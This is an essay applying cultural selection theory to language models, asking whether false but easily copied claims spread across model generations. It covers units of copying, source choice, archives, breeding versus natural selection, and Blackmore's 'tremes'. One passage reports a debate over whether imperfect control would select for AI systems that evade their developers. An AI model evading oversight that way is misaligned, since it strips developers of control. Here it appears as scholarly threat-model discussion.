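Cultural selection theory was developed to explain people, who differ from language models in several ways. Some of these differences make it more likely that false but easily copied content will dominate, and others make it less likely. One difference is that training leaves a model with one large set of adjustable values and no store of separate phrases. Researchers can use Google Scholar to count the papers that contain "vegetative electron microscopy", but they can't count the copies of the phrase inside GPT-3. This could leave the prediction without a definite meaning.

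### What counts as one copy

*Understanding Cultural Fidelity* (Charbonneau, 2019) explains that this problem already exists for people. Two archaeologists may compare the same two pots, one by how well they carry liquid and the other by their decoration. The first may conclude that the potter copied faithfully and the second that the potter copied badly, and both can be right. Researchers have likewise divided the story of Little Red Riding Hood into sequences of events, into 72 plot details, and into single words, and two versions can match closely by one of these measures and hardly at all by another.

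Charbonneau therefore rejects the idea that a way of learning has a single degree of fidelity. Different kinds of copying error often can't be measured on a common scale. Nobody can say, for example, how many typing errors equal a six-degree difference in the notch of an arrowhead. But it still makes sense to ask how reliably a way of learning preserves one kind of thing.

The same holds when models rewrite text. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains preserved a city's name perfectly but lost most of the other details. The choice of unit can even reverse the direction of selection. Suppose 100 pages state a falsehood in the same words, and models turn them into 120 pages that state it, only ten of them in the original words. The sentence left 0.1 copies per original page and is dying out, while the claim left 1.2 and is spreading. The prediction is about truth, so the claim is the right unit. Jansson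 (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, similarly treats every cultural unit as a cluster of smaller ones and chooses the level to suit the application.

Training raises a harder problem, because copying success has no clear value for an answer that can't be traced to particular earlier statements. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, for example, may be generalising from true statements about other countries' capitals, none of which it has copied.

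Heyes (2018), in *Enquire within*, distinguishes replication from reconstruction by the mental process involved, because defining replication as learning that produces close copies would make the claim that it is faithful circular. Replication is fast and involuntary, as when she found that she could recite a Latin grace she had often heard and did not understand, while reconstruction is slow and deliberate. Next-token training resembles replication in that nothing evaluates the text as the model learns it. But it also pulls text towards forms the model already tends to produce, such as "wringed" for "wrung", which is more typical of reconstruction. Her expectation that automatic learning is usually more faithful may therefore not hold for models.

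The best reply is to compare the proportions of true and false answers in the training text and the model's output, rather than trace each answer to a parent text. Researchers can set the first and measure the second. When Churina and colleagues used an even mixture, about 30 percent of the output answers were false and 40 percent were correct, so one round of training multiplied the odds of a false answer over a correct one by roughly 0.75. The two-variant model can use that number directly, although it includes the effect of what the models already knew. Charbonneau points out that researchers can't observe people's mental representations and must judge by what people say and make. With a language model, they can read the probabilities directly. Henrich and Boyd also showed that selection doesn't require exact replicators. The prediction is therefore meaningful for rival answers to the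 same question, though it is undefined for a single statement.

### Learning without choosing a source

People can benefit from good ideas they cannot evaluate. In Heyes's example, a novice copies the boat-builder with the largest fleet. The design will probably be good, because fleets of bad boats shrink. Heyes calls such choices "dumb" and argues that they allow culture to improve even when no learner can tell which variant is better.

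Pre-training has no such rule. The model fits all the documents in its training text, and experiments by Slocum, Schuster and their colleagues suggest that how often a claim is repeated affects what the model learns more than who wrote it. Suppose one reference book gives the right date for a battle and nine web pages give the same wrong one. A reader who trusts the book learns the right date, but a model that reproduces frequencies gives that date a probability of only 10 percent.

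Prestige can also mislead. If the nine pages are right and a famous historian is wrong, the model does better than the historian's admirers. Jansson describes how people who judge claims by their source can adopt packages of unrelated beliefs, so a false belief may spread because people's own side holds it. Not choosing its sources makes a model more likely to learn falsehoods about specialised subjects, where careless writers outnumber careful ones, and less likely to learn them where admired people spread mistakes.

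Developers can choose sources on the model's behalf. If they repeat the reference book twenty times in the training text, the right date's share rises from 10 to 69 percent. This is cruder than the way people choose sources. In Heyes's account, people copy boat-builders about boats and young people about computers, whereas repeating a reference book also spreads its errors on subjects it covers badly.

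Heyes adds that improvements can accumulate only if learners keep what they learned until they pass it on. People often change an idea after using it, as when a cook corrects a wrong baking time. A model can keep giving the same wrong time to a million cooks, because using a model doesn't ordinarily change its weights. Between rounds of training, it preserves true and false answers equally well but doesn't retain the corrections that come from experience.

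### Who pays for a false belief

Someone who believes that a poisonous mushroom is safe may die from eating it, but a model that makes the same claim is not harmed. Boudry makes this point about deception in *What Does AI Want?*. A moth's deceptive markings help its genes leave copies, but whether a deployed model deceives anyone does not affect its future spread. By the same reasoning, whether its answers are true does not affect its spread unless a grader or developer notices.

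*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes culture's dependence on human carriers as weakly limiting its most destructive patterns. An idea that ruins the people who hold it eventually has too few people left to spread it. Machines that produce and pass on ideas remove that limit, which makes it more likely that false but easily copied content will dominate.

Developers do lose money when mistakes drive customers away. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects a system that fails its users to be "severely unfit and soon die out". But customers keep or abandon a whole model, which can produce millions of claims. A developer could lose business over the wrong dose of a common drug, but almost certainly not over the wrong birthday for a minor poet. Competition between models therefore does little to remove false claims about obscure subjects.

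But consequences often fail to correct people too. Bloodletting persisted for centuries although it harmed patients, and people who share a false rumour usually lose nothing. Models have no reputation or group loyalty that would lead them to defend a mistake, though they learn from people who do. The lack of consequences for models should matter most for practical knowledge, where experience used to correct people quickly. Developers can replace some of that correction by running programs and checking calculations, but they have no comparable test for advice on cooking or home repair, where failures happen in people's homes and may never be reported in the training text.

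### Old text that remains available

In a closed loop, a statement that disappears never returns. But in practice, developers keep archives of older human writing, which makes newer falsehoods less likely to replace established truths. People keep archives too, and Jansson notes that writing preserves stories more faithfully than speech. But a person can read only a tiny part of a library, while a developer can train every new model on a large part of it.

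Suppose an archive states a fact in only one document, and each generation trains on a random tenth of the archive. The document has a 65 percent chance of reappearing in the training data within ten generations and a 90 percent chance within 22. Models trained without it may forget the fact, but later models can relearn it because the document stays in the archive.

Archives keep mistakes just as well, so every developer who returns to the scanned papers behind "vegetative electron microscopy" can pick up the phrase again. An archive also has no record of anything after its last document, so relying on it makes outdated answers more common. Jansson raises the possibility that language models will conserve today's norms and biases, because they reproduce what they learned and so shape the text that later models are trained on.

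An archive of fixed size loses influence as the rest of the corpus grows, unless developers give it extra weight. If the corpus doubles in size every generation, an archive that began as the whole corpus makes up only 3 percent of it after five generations.

### How many generations have passed

Weak selection is slow. A falsehood with a 10 percent advantage would take 49 generations to rise from 1 percent to a majority, and after five generations it would have reached only 1.6 percent. If models wrote only a quarter of each generation's training text, and human writing kept the falsehood at its share from the previous generation, the rise to a majority would take about 190 generations. Model-written text has been a sizeable part of the web for only a few years, so the accuracy of today's models, whether high or low, is weak evidence about what models would produce after many generations.

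The delay offers less protection against falsehoods that are already common or that have a large copying advantage. With a 10 percent advantage, a false answer that starts at 40 percent passes 50 percent within five generations. One that starts at 1 percent but is copied at twice the rate of the true answer reaches 24 percent in the same time.

Content is also copied between rounds of training, so counting only the rounds misses copying such as the retellings that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied and the repeated searches that Druck and Smith simulated. *Cognition spaces* describes memes that move back and forth between human and machine minds, so a claim could be rewritten many times before a developer next collects text. With so few generations, weak selection is unlikely to have replaced many truths already, but this isn't evidence against the prediction in the long run.

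### Breeding and natural selection

Developers choose training data with purposes in mind. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals, in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks relied on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have produced both gentle and vicious dogs. Which traits spread depends on what the breeder wants, so they can't be predicted from the three conditions alone.

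They also see natural selection as a poor model for AI development because developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes replace a design completely. The borrowing mixes lines of descent, and the replacements make change abrupt.

Their argument applies to memes too. Breeders' liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why cocker spaniels have them, without describing the spaniels' genes as manipulating breeders. Boudry and Friederich think the meme's point of view is useful when people copy without much reflection, and less useful when they deliberately direct their traditions. Similarly, if a developer deletes a claim because it failed a fact-check, the claim is copied less because of that decision, so its low copying success doesn't explain why the developer deleted it.

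Design also makes long forecasts unreliable, because designers can change the rules and a small advantage compounds only while the rules stay the same. A 10 percent advantage over twenty generations multiplies the odds of a false answer by 6.7. If a new rule then left each false answer with half as many copies as each true one, three generations would more than reverse that increase.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, accept that breeding differs from natural selection, but doubt that breeders will stay in control. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes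 it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Domestication made farm animals easier to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system evade their control.

Boudry answers that today's systems have always been domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

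Their dispute concerns AI systems that might reproduce, but controlling that reproduction would not determine what happens to the claims inside those systems. The warning about imperfect control also applies to claims, without any assumption about intelligence or escape. False statements can spread if a filter consistently misses them, as human evaluators missed errors in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

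A developer who generates and grades a synthetic corpus chooses its content deliberately, as a breeder chooses animals, while nobody controls which model-written pages appear on the web. Even within a developer's own corpus, selection may have effects that nobody intended. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for people who changed a breed simply by favouring certain animals. Developers who select for approval can change the share of false claims in the same way. Deliberate selection therefore makes false content less likely to dominate only where developers test for truth.

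### Blackmore's third replicator

Some defenders of the comparison think it understates the role of machines. Blackmore argues in *Temes* (2010) that genes were the first replicator, memes were the second, and digital information that machines copy, vary and select is emerging as a third. She first proposed this in a 2008 lecture and now calls such information "tremes" (Blackmore, *Tremes*).

In 2010 she conceded that people still did most of the selecting, and that memes nearly always succeeded because someone liked them or found them useful. Her best candidates for copying, variation and selection without people were search engines, some spam filters and computer viruses that their creators had abandoned. By the time of the talk described in the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, she considered this process a reality. The account gives the software that tailors advertisements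 at Amazon and Google as an example.

Language models fit her definition better than search engines did. One model writes several versions of a passage, another grades them, and a third trains on those graded highest. This goes beyond the claim in *Machine culture* that machines mediate or generate culture. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports small models that reproduce themselves with heritable variation. Over longer lineages, content that affected the models' success adapted, while neutral content drifted. The paper describes this as unlikely for large, capable models, and a lineage that learns to copy itself perfectly stops evolving.

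The roboticist Alan Winfield objected in 2010 that most of what machines stored was ordinary human culture in digital form, and that no technology was yet autonomous enough to need a new term. His objection still partly holds, because models learned most of their claims from people, but it is weaker now that models write and grade text for one another.

Blackmore also denies that people can steer the process: "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." This directly challenges the breeding comparison. A developer can change its own filter, but not the filters of every other developer or the contents of the web. If she is right, a single developer's rules would protect its own models better than they would protect the common pool of text.

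But her theory doesn't imply that falsehoods will dominate. Information can be copied, varied and selected whether or not it is true, and the definition doesn't specify what machines select for. With a third replicator, selection would depend on what graders and search systems score highly rather than on what people like. That could favour a false answer that a grader rates well or a true one that passes a test.

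### Memetics without measurements

Some critics think this vocabulary explains nothing. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, Edmonds (2002) warned that memetics would be "selected out" unless it became more than a conceptual framework. Edmonds was an editor of the *Journal of Memetics*. According to *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), the journal began in 1997 and closed in 2005 because it received too few good submissions. The journal's last issue included a paper by Edmonds on why memetics had failed to produce substantive results.

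The objection applies to anyone who calls a common falsehood a successful meme and says nothing more. Rana and Singh (2026) make a similar demand of Müller and colleagues in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it.

The theory of drift has passed a strong test, since Le used it to predict the loss of rare words without adjusting any parameters. Selection between true and false answers has not been tested as strongly. Krestnikov ran only one round of training, and in Le's experiment with addresses, the current and outdated addresses were equally easy to copy.

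A proper test would measure the copying ratio for many pairs of rival answers in a single round, including pairs in which the false answer is shorter or fits a more familiar pattern. Researchers would use those ratios to forecast each answer's share after ten generations before training the successive models. If the forecasts failed, differences in copying success would not explain which answers prevailed, even if most of the prevailing answers were false.
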